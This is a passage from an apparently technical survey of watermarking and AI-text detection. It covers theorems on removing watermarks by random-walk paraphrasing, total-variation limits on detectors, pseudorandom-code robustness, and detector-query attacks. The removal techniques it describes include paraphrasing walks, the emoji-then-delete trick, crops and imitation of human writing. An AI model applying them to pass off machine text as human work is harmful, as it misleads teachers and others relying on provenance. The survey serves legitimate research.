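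Many attacks do not need full mixing, however. A green-list watermark is spread over individual word choices, so replacing most of the phrases removes it even if the thesis never changes. Slow movement between theses protects a watermark only if the thesis carries part of the mark. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that the theorem does not identify when a given mark disappears, and they prove a separate limit based on the share of corrupted symbols.

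### Does every markable prompt allow the attack?

No perturbation oracle can exist for a prompt with only one right answer, such as a set of linear equations to solve in a fixed format. The answer to such a prompt cannot be watermarked either, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack should be possible wherever watermarking is.

A watermark needs many good answers, but the attack also needs a route between them. Such a route is plausible for essays, but having many good answers doesn't prove that one exists. A puzzle might have thousands of solutions, each of which fails if anyone changes a single symbol. The provider could watermark these solutions by choosing among them, but an attacker making small edits couldn't get from one to another. The theorem also allows larger changes, so the attacker could use a tool that produces a new solution each time. But that tool would have to solve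 the puzzle, and the attacker would no longer be much weaker than the model.

### Why stronger models may favour the attacker

Zhang and colleagues offer a thought experiment about models that follow more complicated instructions. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and let h be a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶. The attacker adds to the prompt the condition that the answer y must satisfy h(y) < 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. A model that obeys the instruction then has no choice of answers with which to embed a watermark.

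The attacker doesn't know N, but can search for it by trying different values. Even with the right value, the number of good answers that meet the condition varies by chance. When N is large, that number is zero about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time, and more than one the remaining 26% of the time. The attacker can mix a random string, called a salt, into the hash and try again.

Zhang and colleagues did not propose this as a practical attack, and they noted in November 2023 that models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. Finding the right answer is harder than evaluating the hash. If h behaved like a truly random function, the model would have to try about N answers, which is infeasible when N is 2¹⁰⁰. The thought experiment therefore needs a simple hash whose structure a capable model could exploit. Even without hashing, every condition that rules out half of the good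 answers removes about one bit of the choice on which a watermark relies.

Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that checking an answer is easier than producing one. As models improve, attackers get better graders and better tools for altering text, images and sound, while the methods for planting and detecting marks benefit less. They say they have no formal proof of this. The argument is most convincing for ordinary essays and pictures, where a modest model can distinguish good work from bad. It is weaker for a long technical report, where one altered phrase may introduce an error that only a model as strong as the author would detect.

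### When the quality oracle makes mistakes

The theorem assumes an exact quality oracle. If a real oracle's score is always within η of the true score, the final text loses at most 2η in quality, however many steps the walk takes, because the attacker compares every candidate with the original rather than with the previous step.

Rare but serious errors are more dangerous, because bad texts vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good essays and 2²⁰⁰ bad ones, and the grader wrongly accepts one bad essay in a million. It then accepts about 2¹⁸⁰ bad essays. A walk that mixed fully and weighted every accepted text equally would almost certainly end on a bad one. A perturbation oracle that is more likely to propose fluent wording reduces this danger. Stopping early also reduces it, but the mixing guarantee then no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues removed several published watermarks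 using imperfect graders, with a small loss of quality, so these errors don't always prevent the attack from working in practice.

### When the meaning has to stay the same

A watermarking scheme can hide its mark in a story's plot or character names. Zhang and colleagues accept that removing such a mark may require changing those details. They think the right test of an attack's output is how well it responds to the prompt, because that is what most attackers care about. Someone who requests a fake news story about an event wants it to be convincing, and may not mind if the attack changes a quoted bystander.

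If the attacker wants to preserve the meaning of the marked response, the quality function could give a score of zero to any text that departs from it. The walk would then stay among paraphrases of the response, and its stationary distribution would depend on that meaning. If the key helped to choose the meaning, the end point would still carry information about the key, and the proof would fail at the step that treats the end point and the key as independent.

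The proof still works if the prompt fixes the meaning. A request to translate a given paragraph produces roughly the same content whichever key is used, so only the wording can carry the mark. The theorem then applies to an attacker who must translate faithfully, as long as the walk can move from one faithful translation to another.

A designer can exploit the other case by putting the mark in the meaning. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) uses an encoder to turn each response into a representation of its meaning, and proves that the mark survives changes that approximately preserve this representation. Averaged over the key, the marked model's output follows the original distribution. Strong detection requires high semantic entropy, meaning that the model could have said many different things. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, this is a weak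 watermark, since the guarantee does not cover an attacker who is free to say something else. Even a rewrite that a reader considers faithful is covered only if the encoder gives it a similar representation.

### A limit on detectors without a key

Post-hoc detectors have no key, so the random-walk theorem does not apply to them. The overlap between human and machine writing limits their accuracy instead.

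We can treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. A detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the probability that an AI text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a human text does, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV.

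Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a bound on the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the detector's threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The bound is

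AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a tenth of human texts contain something the model never writes, a tenth of AI texts contain something humans never write, and the remaining nine tenths of each follow the same distribution. TV is then 0.1. Given one text from each source, the best detector ranks them correctly if either contains a giveaway. In the other 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), neither does, and the detector has to guess, so it is right half the time. Its AUROC is 0.19 + 0.81/2 = 0.595, which matches the formula.

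The table gives the limits for three values of TV. The last column uses the standard formula (1 − TV)/2, which Schnell (2026) derives in *Who Wrote This?* for the case where human and AI texts are equally common.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate with 1% false positives | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
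| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

These limits hold even for a detector built from the exact distributions and given unlimited computing power. The AUROC figures are upper bounds, and for some pairs of distributions the best achievable AUROC is lower. If the model writes exactly like a human nine times in ten and otherwise uses a phrase no human would, TV is still 0.1 but the best AUROC is only 0.55.

The bound makes detection hopeless only if TV is small, and Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will make it smaller. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, compared the sequences of groups in GPT-2's output with those in web text, and found that the estimated TV fell as the model grew. Grouping words can hide differences but can't create them, so the TV between the full distributions may be much larger than these estimates. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text. A chatbot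 trained to give helpful answers won't necessarily move closer to human writing as it improves.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised another objection in a later paper. Computers generate text with pseudorandom numbers computed from a short seed. With a 128-bit seed, a model can give at most 2¹²⁸ different responses to a prompt, and a human would almost never write any of them. TV would then be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no efficient detector could exploit this difference without knowing the seed, because that would require breaking the pseudorandom generator. They proved that the original bound holds for efficient detectors with only a negligible correction.

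A watermark escapes the bound because it deliberately makes the model's output differ from human writing in a way that can be detected with the key. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore applied the same reasoning to paraphrases, comparing an AI paraphraser's rewrites of a marked passage with human rewrites of it. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human rewrites, it can flag at most 11% of the AI rewrites. They conclude that a good paraphraser either removes the mark or causes the detector to wrongly flag human writing. But a mark carried by the meaning would also survive in faithful human rewrites, and flagging those is an error for some purposes but not if the detector is meant to trace where the content came from.

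### Whether more samples restore detection

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that the bound applies to a single sample. A detector judging a social media account can read hundreds of posts, and small differences add up across them.

Suppose a feature appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of human posts, and no other clue improves detection. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is then 0.1, and a detector that sees one post errs 45% of the time on average. A detector that sees 100 independent posts from the same source, and checks whether more than half have the feature, errs about 16% of the time. With 1,000 posts, it errs less than 0.1% of the time. Unless the sources are identical, the TV between collections of independent samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples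 grows.

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, an AUROC of A requires on the order of (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)) samples. Ignoring constant factors, an AUROC of 0.99 takes about 460 samples when TV is 0.1 and 46,000 when it is 0.01. Hard cases require this many, but if each source has giveaways that the other never produces, as in the example with the tenths, on the order of 1/TV samples are usually enough. In that example, fewer than 1% of 50-text collections would contain no giveaway.

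Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how much evidence it takes to make up for a small remaining gap. Detection depends on how many samples a detector can get and whether they are really independent.

A teacher usually has one essay, and Sadasivan and colleagues object that the teacher can't ask for a hundred more. They also object that sentences in the same document are correlated and that a person may edit some of a bot's posts. Correlation is the most serious of these problems for anyone who treats an essay's sentences as separate samples. In an extreme case, every sentence would reword the first, and a longer essay would contain no more evidence than a short one. Schnell notes more generally that extra text can't make the best possible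 detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero.

Chakraborty and colleagues also have a theorem for dependent samples. They divide the text into independent topics of c sentences each and use ρ for the strength of the dependence between sentences on the same topic. This dependence adds a term to the number of sentences required for detection. For a text of n sentences, the term is nρ(1 − 1/c)/TV, which grows in proportion to n. With ten sentences per topic, ρ = 0.5 and TV = 0.1, it equals 4.5n. Constants aside, n would have to be larger than 4.5n, so under this formula no amount of text would be enough.

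That formula is too pessimistic, because a detector could keep one sentence from each topic and treat those sentences as independent. It would then need as many independent topics as the original theorem needs samples. When TV is 0.1, that means hundreds of topics, which a bot that posts often may cover but a student essay will not.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves an error bound that counts only a share 1 − α of a long text as independent evidence. The bound still shrinks exponentially with length, but the exponent contains the factor (1 − α)². If half of the text adds nothing new, the detector needs four times as much text for the same bound. The result assumes that the independent share stays constant as the text grows, which may not hold for an essay that keeps returning to the same few ideas.

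### Many kinds of human writing

All of these calculations use a single distribution of human writing, which does not exist. Children, lawyers and people writing in a second language write differently from each other, perhaps more than some of them differ from a chatbot. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) frames detection as a test in which the hypothesis that a human wrote the text covers many distributions. As that paper notes, a developer can sample from an AI model as often as necessary but cannot sample the writing of every group of students that way.

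The bound then applies to each group separately. Suppose a school wants at most 1% false positives in every group. If the total variation distance between the chatbot's writing and students' writing is 0.9 for most students but only 0.3 for one group, the detector can catch at most 31% of AI essays. Catching more would mean falsely flagging more than 1% of that group's own essays. Collecting more essays from each student could help, but the detector would still need to know how that student, or similar students, normally write.

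### Rewriting towards a human target

The many-sample argument also assumes that the AI distribution is fixed, but an attacker can try to shift it. Ponde and colleagues analysed an attacker who has examples of human writing and imitates it using the sentence-by-sentence walk described earlier. Unlike the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, this one must preserve both quality and content at every step.

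A language model scores each version of the text, and a number β controls how strongly the walk prefers high-scoring versions. Ponde and colleagues assume that human writing on every topic follows the resulting distribution with the same β. The attacker estimates β from m human texts, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m, and then runs the walk. The distance between the rewritten text and human writing is at most the sum of the errors from stopping the walk early and from misjudging β.

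The TV across 100 independent texts is at most 100 times the TV for one, so an attacker who wants to keep the total below 0.1 can aim for 0.001 per text. In the idealised 20-sentence example with half of the rewrites accepted, reducing the walk's error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 90 more attempts. Reducing the error from β by the same factor takes a hundred times as many human texts. If the assumption about β holds, an attacker with a large archive of suitable writing could therefore keep the total TV low even as the detector collects more samples.

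Ponde and colleagues also proved a version of the result without that assumption, in which the attacker learns to rewrite directly from human texts with the same content. The number of texts needed then grows with the number of possible versions of the text. Twenty sentences with three phrasings each give about 3.5 billion versions, and an error of 0.01 would require roughly 35 trillion human texts, ignoring constant factors. A practical attacker therefore depends on the shared β, and they acknowledge that training the scoring model on human text does not guarantee a shared β.

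## Guarantees proved against attackers with a limited number of edits

Under the assumptions of the random-walk theorem, an attacker who can rewrite a text freely can remove any watermark. Proofs of robustness therefore assume a limit on how much the attacker may change, usually some share of the bits or tokens. Most of these proofs use pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024.

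An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it after some symbols have changed. This redundancy creates a pattern that outsiders can usually spot. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look like random bits to anyone without the key, so a watermark built from them can be both robust and undetectable. A basic watermark needs to encode only one message, "this is marked".

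### Hidden parity checks

The secret key is a list of parity checks. A parity check is a rule that a few chosen positions in a string of bits must contain an even number of ones. If a check covers positions 2, 5 and 7, a string with 1, 0 and 1 in those positions passes, and a string with 1, 0 and 0 fails. A random string passes any given check half the time.

The code works as follows:

1. The provider draws r random checks, each covering t of the n positions in a codeword.
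2. The provider finds a set of strings, called generators, that pass every check. Adding two of them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another string that passes.
3. To make a codeword, the provider adds up a random selection of generators, flips a small share of the bits at random, and adds a fixed random string called a pad.
4. To test a string, the detector removes the pad and counts the checks that fail. About half fail on an unmarked string, and noticeably fewer on a marked one.

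Without the deliberate flips in the third step, anyone who collected enough codewords could find the checks by solving linear equations. With the flips, security depends on an assumption called learning parity with noise. The assumption concerns a secret string of bits and a long list of random subsets of its positions. For each subset, someone reports whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there, but a fixed share of the reports are wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these reports from coin tosses. Each bit of a codeword is a report of this kind, about a secret that the provider draws afresh for each codeword.

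The assumption concerns random subsets, but the generators have to satisfy the hidden checks. Christ and Gunn address this mismatch in two ways. The first uses so few generators that the checks are statistically undetectable, but the noisy-parity problem must then be hard even for attackers who run for roughly 2^√n steps. The second adds an assumption that nobody can efficiently tell whether a random-looking set of generators hides a sparse check. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem had already refuted this extra assumption for the settings in an earlier version of the paper. Christ and Gunn changed the settings and kept their results.

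### How many flips the checks survive

A check on t bits still passes if an even number of them have flipped. If each bit flips independently with probability p, this happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ/2.

The formula follows from assigning +1 to each bit that stayed the same and −1 to each bit that flipped. Each value averages 1 − 2p, so the product of t independent values averages (1 − 2p)ᵗ. The product is +1 exactly when the check passes.

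For t = 3 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.756, which is the sum of the probabilities that no bits flip (0.729) and that exactly two flip (0.027). At p = 0.3, the check passes with probability 0.532. At p = 0.5, the probability is 0.5, and no signal is left however many checks the detector uses.

When p is below 0.5, more checks can make up for a weak signal. An unmarked string passes r/2 checks on average, with a standard deviation of √r/2. A marked string exceeds that average by a mean of (1 − 2p)ᵗ × √r standard deviations. The table shows how many checks are needed for this mean to reach 4, the threshold suggested for green lists.

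| Bits per check (t) | Share of bits flipped (p) | Chance that a check passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.756 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.532 | about 3,900 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.534 | about 3,400 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.500008 | about 57 billion |

Short checks are much more robust but easier to guess. A 4,000-bit codeword has about 11 billion possible three-bit checks, few enough for a computer to test them all against a collection of marked outputs, but about 3 × 10³⁴ possible twelve-bit checks. Christ and Gunn let the check length t grow with the logarithm of the codeword length n, which is about as long as checks can be if the code must survive flips in a constant fraction of its bits. An attacker can then find a check in about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than the exponential time that cryptographers prefer. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted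 Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) notes that every earlier pseudorandom code is vulnerable to attacks this fast.

### Steering a language model with a codeword

A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The watermark replaces this randomness with a codeword. Suppose the model writes in bits and the next bit is 1 with probability a. If a is at most one half, the watermarked model writes 1 with probability 2a when the codeword bit is 1, and always writes 0 when the codeword bit is 0. If a is above one half, it always writes 1 when the codeword bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 2a − 1 when the codeword bit is 0.

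For example, if the model would normally write 1 with probability a = 0.3, the watermarked model writes 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1 and probability 0 when it is 0. The average probability is still 0.3, and since the codeword looks random, users can't tell the difference. Each bit of text matches its codeword bit 80% of the time. The match rate is 100% when a is 0.5, but only 51% when a is 0.01. The detector treats the text as a noisy copy of the codeword, so it needs neither the prompt nor the model.

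Predictable text therefore adds errors even without an attack. Errors from independent sources combine by multiplying their values of 1 − 2p, where p is each source's error rate. If a is 0.3 throughout, the text disagrees with the codeword 20% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.6. Deliberate noise of 5% gives 0.9, and an attacker who flips 10% of the bits gives 0.8. The product is 0.432, equivalent to flipping 28% of the bits. With three-bit checks, the detector would need about 2,500 checks, compared with about 650 without the attack.

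Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. A provider can encode each token as a string of bits and generate the string one bit at a time, or assign each token a single random bit.

### Which edits the theorems cover

The code has a different guarantee from the watermark. It tolerates any pattern of flips affecting less than a fixed share of the bits, and that share can be any value below one half. This holds even if the attacker sees the codeword before choosing which bits to flip, as long as they don't know the key. The code can tolerate these flips because the pad hides the codeword's structure. The attacker's choice therefore can't depend on where the checks are, and the flips affect the checks much as random flips would.

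For the watermark, Christ and Gunn prove the following, provided that the text has enough entropy:

- Substitutions: the watermark survives if each bit flips independently at random, at any fixed rate below one half.
- Deletions: it also survives if each bit disappears independently at random, at any fixed rate below one, but only for text that meets an extra condition.
- Cropping: the detector still works on an excerpt with enough entropy, because the model embeds one codeword after another and the detector needs only one.

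The theorems do not cover insertions. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, observe that a simple change to the proof extends the first guarantee to substitutions that an attacker chooses. No such simple change works for deletions.

Deleting one bit shifts all the later ones, so the code's checks are applied to the wrong bits. To handle deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals it. A random block of 10,001 bits typically has about 100 more of one value than the other. If deletions are spread evenly, the detector can divide the remaining bits into equal blocks, and most blocks will still have the right majority. An attacker who bunched the deletions together would misalign the blocks.

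The blocks also make the text very long. In the proof, each block has to be longer than the original codeword, so a codeword of 1,000 bits becomes more than a million bits. Even at 17 bits per token, that is about 59,000 tokens.

The extra condition for deletions is that the errors from predictable text behave like independent coin tosses, which roughly means that the text has high entropy and repeats few words. Mazor and colleagues call this unrealistic because ordinary language is full of phrases in which one word makes the next predictable. They also point out that the condition excludes a well-known attack, in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The emojis are predictable, so they carry more errors than the words around them.

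### The most that any code can tolerate

Francati and colleagues asked whether a better design could survive more changes. They reduced a watermark to what they call a messageless code. Its decoder returns "valid" for an untouched codeword, "tampered" for an altered one, and "invalid" for everything else. Any fixed string must be "invalid" under almost every key, which is the usual false-positive rule. Any robust watermark yields such a code when the prompt is fixed and the marked answers are treated as codewords, so a limit on these codes also applies to watermarks.

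Suppose an attacker replaces every symbol of a codeword with a fresh random one. The result is a random string unrelated to the key, so the decoder must label it "invalid". But it is also an altered codeword, so a decoder that tolerated this much change would have to label the same string "tampered" as well, which is impossible.

If an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of q symbols, each replacement matches the original with probability 1/q, so the attack changes a share of about 1 − 1/q. No code can reliably tolerate more changes than that, which is half of the symbols for bits and three quarters for an alphabet of four. Accepting more false positives hardly helps, because a decoder that wrongly flags a tenth of random strings will still miss about nine tenths of these attacks.

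Francati and colleagues also built a code that comes as close to the limit as the designer likes. In its simplest form, the codeword is the secret key, and the decoder counts the positions where a string differs from it. With 10,000 bits, a decoder that accepts up to 4,500 differences wrongly flags a random string less than once in 10²² attempts. To make the codewords look random, the encoder masks each one using a public counter that never repeats. Unlike Christ and Gunn's code, which needs no counter, this one requires the decoder to know the counter value for the text it is checking, which is awkward for a teacher who has only an isolated paragraph.

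The limit is less informative for text than it seems. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives a threshold of 99.999%, but replacing every token at random would leave an attacker with gibberish. The share of tokens an attacker needs to change depends on how many tokens are plausible at each point. In the earlier example of a model writing a random sequence of "Zero" and "One", an attacker needs to change only half of the tokens, however large the vocabulary.

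### A crop that flips half the bits

Francati and colleagues tested the limit on a watermark for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator starts from 16,384 random numbers, and the watermark uses a pseudorandom codeword to set their signs. The detector works backwards from the image to estimate the signs, and gets about 90% of them right if the image is unedited.

Noise, blur and colour changes flipped at most 26% of the signs, and the decoder corrected nearly all of these errors. Saving the picture as a JPEG at 15% quality flipped 32% of the signs and visibly damaged the picture, but the watermark survived. Cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel picture and enlarging the rest to the original size flipped about half of the signs, although the picture looked almost the same. The decoder then failed in every one of more than 1,000 trials.

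In the example shown, 48.07% of the signs flipped. Someone who had stored the exact codeword could still have recognised it, because with 16,384 signs this is almost five standard deviations below 50%. A detector that relies on three-bit checks could not, because by the formula above it would need nearly 5 billion checks, but a codeword of this length has at most 16,384 independent ones.

The crop seems to have moved the signal rather than destroyed it, because shrinking a picture and enlarging it again, which leaves everything in place, flipped only 12% of the signs. A detector that tried different crops and enlargements before reading the signs might recover the watermark. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking edit can use up this design's whole error budget, but not that every image watermark must fail this way.

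### Insertions, deletions and predictable text

Text has a similar alignment problem, because adding one word moves all the later ones. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) dealt with this by comparing the text with a long secret sequence in a way that allows for insertions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra note that this method is provably robust to a constant share of substitutions, but only to a slightly shrinking share of edits once insertions and deletions are allowed. The method also limits variety, since with a secret sequence of 10,000 tokens, a user who repeats a prompt should expect a repeated answer after roughly 100 attempts.

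Golowich and Moitra make the order of symbols irrelevant by treating each symbol of the text as the number of a position in a hidden string of bits. The bit at that position is 1 if the symbol appears anywhere in the text and 0 otherwise. The string 01101001 has ones at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the text could be "5 2 8 3" or the same symbols in any other order. Deleting the 8 or inserting a 7 changes one bit without shifting the others, and a substitution changes at most two bits.

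With some added redundancy, this code survives an attacker who edits nearly all of its symbols. The watermark tolerates far fewer edits, because predictable text uses up most of the code's tolerance before the attacker changes anything. For a parameter α, the general theorem covers text with more than 6α times the maximum entropy and attackers who edit less than α²/24 of the tokens. Text with half the maximum entropy would be safe against about 3 edits per 10,000 tokens. Ordinary prose, with about one bit of entropy per token out of a possible 17, would be safe against about one edit per 250,000 tokens. A tighter proof might raise these limits.

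The theorem also needs an enormous vocabulary. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of consecutive tokens as single symbols. But with a 1,000-bit hidden string and text at half the maximum entropy, each group would need about 24 tokens. Changing one token would change the symbol for its whole group, and inserting one could shift all the groups after it.

Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed the need for a large vocabulary. They start with an ordinary error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions, relabel the symbols at each position and add noise. Their watermark survives edits to a constant fraction of the text, even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A provider could therefore publish the key and let anyone check a text without making the watermark easier to remove, but the watermark would no longer be undetectable.

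This result depends on a new conjecture that the scrambled codewords look random. The conjecture follows from an older one that cryptographers proposed for private database searches. The paper proves that very small collections of codewords are almost perfectly random, and that for some codes, leaving out any one of the three scrambling steps makes the codewords easy to recognise. No efficient attack is known when all three steps are used, but the conjecture has had much less testing than the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard.

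Mazor and colleagues (2026) adapted these codes to real vocabularies and predictable text. Their model draws two candidate tokens, and a secret function assigns each token a bit. If the candidates have different bits, the model outputs the one whose bit matches the codeword. Otherwise, it picks one at random. Each candidate comes from the model's own distribution, so the text looks the same as it would without the watermark.

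If a token has a probability of at most one half, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and their bits differ in half of those cases. The model can therefore choose the matching token at least a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases it matches by chance half the time, so the overall match rate is at least 5/8. A detector with three-bit checks would need about 65,000 tokens that only just meet this condition, and so a text at least that long, even if nobody had edited it. The scheme makes it possible in principle to mark low-entropy text, but an essay is too short for this version of it.

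The table compares the guarantees. The shares in the second and third rows leave out constant factors, and the share in the second row also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Watermark | Changes it survives | Who chooses the changes | What the text must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Just under half of the bits substituted | Chance | High entropy |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Edits to a share α⁷ of the symbols | An attacker who may have the key | Entropy of α per symbol, from a small alphabet |
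| Golowich and Moitra | Edits to a share α² of the tokens | An attacker without the key | Entropy proportional to α, from a very large vocabulary |
| Mazor and colleagues | Just under half of the tokens substituted | Chance picks the positions, and the attacker sets the replacements in advance | One bit of entropy in a fixed share of tokens |

If the permuted-codes conjecture holds, the watermark from Mazor and colleagues also survives edits that an attacker chooses. When a share δ of the tokens has one bit of entropy, the attacker can edit a share of about δ⁴ without removing the watermark. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is 6% for δ = 0.5 and 0.01% for δ = 0.1. Across all of these results, the proofs allow large changes only when the changes are at least partly random rather than fully chosen by an attacker.

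### How well edit counts describe rewriting

Golowich and Moitra defend edit counts by pointing to honest editors, who improve a text without caring about the watermark, and lazy attackers, such as a student with an essay due in an hour. They argue that a useful watermark should at least survive someone who swaps 5% of the words for synonyms, and an edit count describes that person well.

A limit on the number of edits is a poor model of paraphrasing. Changing "The committee rejected the proposal" to "The proposal was rejected by the committee" takes four edits to a five-word sentence and preserves the meaning, while inserting "never" before "rejected" takes one edit and reverses it. Moving a 200-token paragraph to another place in a 1,000-token essay takes 400 edits, or 40% of the essay's length, even though every sentence stays the same. The watermark might also survive if the paragraphs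 are long enough to hold whole codewords, but this can't be proved from the number of edits alone.

A guarantee also depends on whether edits are counted in bits or tokens. If a scheme writes each token as 17 bits, replacing one word with a synonym may flip eight or nine of them at once. Independent flips scattered through the text don't match this pattern, so Mazor and colleagues count changes to whole tokens instead. Their random attacker can use a thesaurus, but it has to decide on the possible replacements for each word in advance and, unlike a paraphrasing language model, can't take the rest of the sentence into account.

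A proof against chosen edits covers the paraphrasing model as long as its edits stay within the limit. A thorough paraphrase changes most of the words, so it will exceed every limit proved so far for ordinary prose. The existing theorems are better suited to typing errors, light copy-editing and excerpts.

### Guarantees based on meaning

Francati and colleagues conclude that much greater robustness will probably require using the meaning or structure of the content. The semantic watermark described earlier already has a robustness proof based on meaning. The proof covers any rewrite that the watermark's encoder represents in nearly the same way, no matter how many words change.

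An attacker with a copy of the encoder could try many faithful paraphrases of a text and keep the one whose encoding differs most from the original's. To extend the theorem's guarantee to paraphrasing, the designer would have to show that faithful paraphrases with very different encodings are rare or hard to find. That is a claim about the encoder, and it needs experiments as well as proofs.

For a translation, where only the wording can carry a mark, the available guarantees are still the ones that count edits.

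## Guarantees proved against attackers who can query the detector

A provider that lets people check content for a watermark also lets attackers test their edits. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) point out that Google already offers public checks for its SynthID watermark and that Anthropic has announced a detection service for text, partly because of EU rules. Each detection result depends on the secret key, so the detector gives attackers an oracle, much as a decryption service does.

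An attacker who only collects marked outputs resembles the IND-CPA attacker. An attacker who can also query the detector, but only until receiving the content to be attacked, corresponds to the IND-CCA1 attacker. If the attacker can keep querying after that, the match is IND-CCA2.

### Users who send more than one prompt

Some robustness guarantees fail even when the attacker cannot query the detector. Many definitions of robustness consider only one response to one prompt, but ordinary users send several prompts and adjust each one to the previous answer. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* calls this adaptive prompting and gives an example, suggested by Christ and Gunn, of a scheme that adaptive prompting defeats.

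The example alters a robust scheme so that the model first checks the prompt for a watermark. The model then answers with marked text as usual, unless the prompt is marked, in which case it answers with unmarked text. An attacker who can send only one prompt has no marked text to put in it, so the altered scheme is as robust as the original in the one-prompt game. With a second prompt, the attacker can paste in the first answer and receive unmarked text without any editing.

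No provider would build this on purpose, but because it is possible, each scheme needs its own proof that it withstands adaptive prompting. The paper gave one for the 2023 scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. The proof requires that one sufficiently unpredictable block of text survive word for word. The paper also conjectured that Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code, which tolerates many more changes, withstands adaptive prompting too.

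### Ideal pseudorandom codes

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth et al., 2024) proved that conjecture for a slightly modified version of the code. In the paper's adaptive robustness game, the attacker collects as many codewords as they like and then submits a string. The attacker wins if the string differs from one of those codewords in at most a fraction δ of its bits and the decoder fails to recognise it. In a stronger version, the attacker also has the encoding key and can choose the encoder's random bits. The code withstands both attackers for any δ below one half.

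The earlier argument relied on a secret pad to hide the code's structure, but the encoding key includes the pad, so anyone with the key can remove it. The new proof relies on the number of parity checks the detector might be using. With 4,096-bit codewords, 12-bit checks and 72 generators, roughly ten trillion checks are consistent with what the attacker can see, and the detector uses a small random sample of them. Alrabiah and colleagues showed that if fewer than half of the bits have flipped, noticeably more than half of all these checks still pass. The attacker cannot tell which checks are in the sample and so cannot target them, which means the same excess appears in the detector's sample.

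A watermark can withstand an attacker who queries its detector only if it is built on a code that withstands the same kind of queries to its decoder. This follows from the case where the prompt always asks for a random sequence of two words. The marked responses are then codewords and the detector is their decoder, so any series of decoder queries that broke the code would also break the watermark.

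Alrabiah and colleagues define security against such queries by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the attacker queries the actual encoder and decoder. In the ideal world, the encoder returns fresh random strings and keeps a list of them. If a submitted string is within δ of a listed one, the decoder returns the message that goes with the listed string. It rejects everything else. A code is ideal if no efficient attacker can tell the two worlds apart. Hopper and colleagues' ideal scheme also kept a list, but a codeword, unlike a picture, has no unmarked original for an attacker to submit.

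In the ideal world, attackers can work out every answer by comparing the string with the codewords they already have, so they learn nothing from queries. An ordinary decoder can leak information because it is too robust. It may accept some strings beyond the limit and reject others, depending on the hidden checks, so an attacker who tests such strings could learn about the key.

The fix is to give the decoder a sharp limit on how many errors it accepts. Each codeword carries a random seed and an authentication tag as well as its message, and the encoder uses a secret function to derive its random choices from the seed and message. The decoder recovers the seed and message, rebuilds the original codeword, and rejects the string if it differs from that codeword in too many places. The tag prevents attackers from creating their own codewords.

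The construction works for any δ below one quarter. No code that carries more than one message can do better, because two random codewords differ in about half of their bits. An attacker can therefore build a string that differs from each in about a quarter of its bits, and the decoder cannot return both messages. If the attacker also holds the encoding key, the proof must treat a hash function as perfectly random, and the construction tolerates changes to at most 1/32 of the bits.

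Attackers in these games may query the detector at any time and base each query on earlier answers. The results cover only substitutions, so they suit image watermarks with a fixed number of values better than text, where words can be inserted or removed.

### Why some sign flips are cheap

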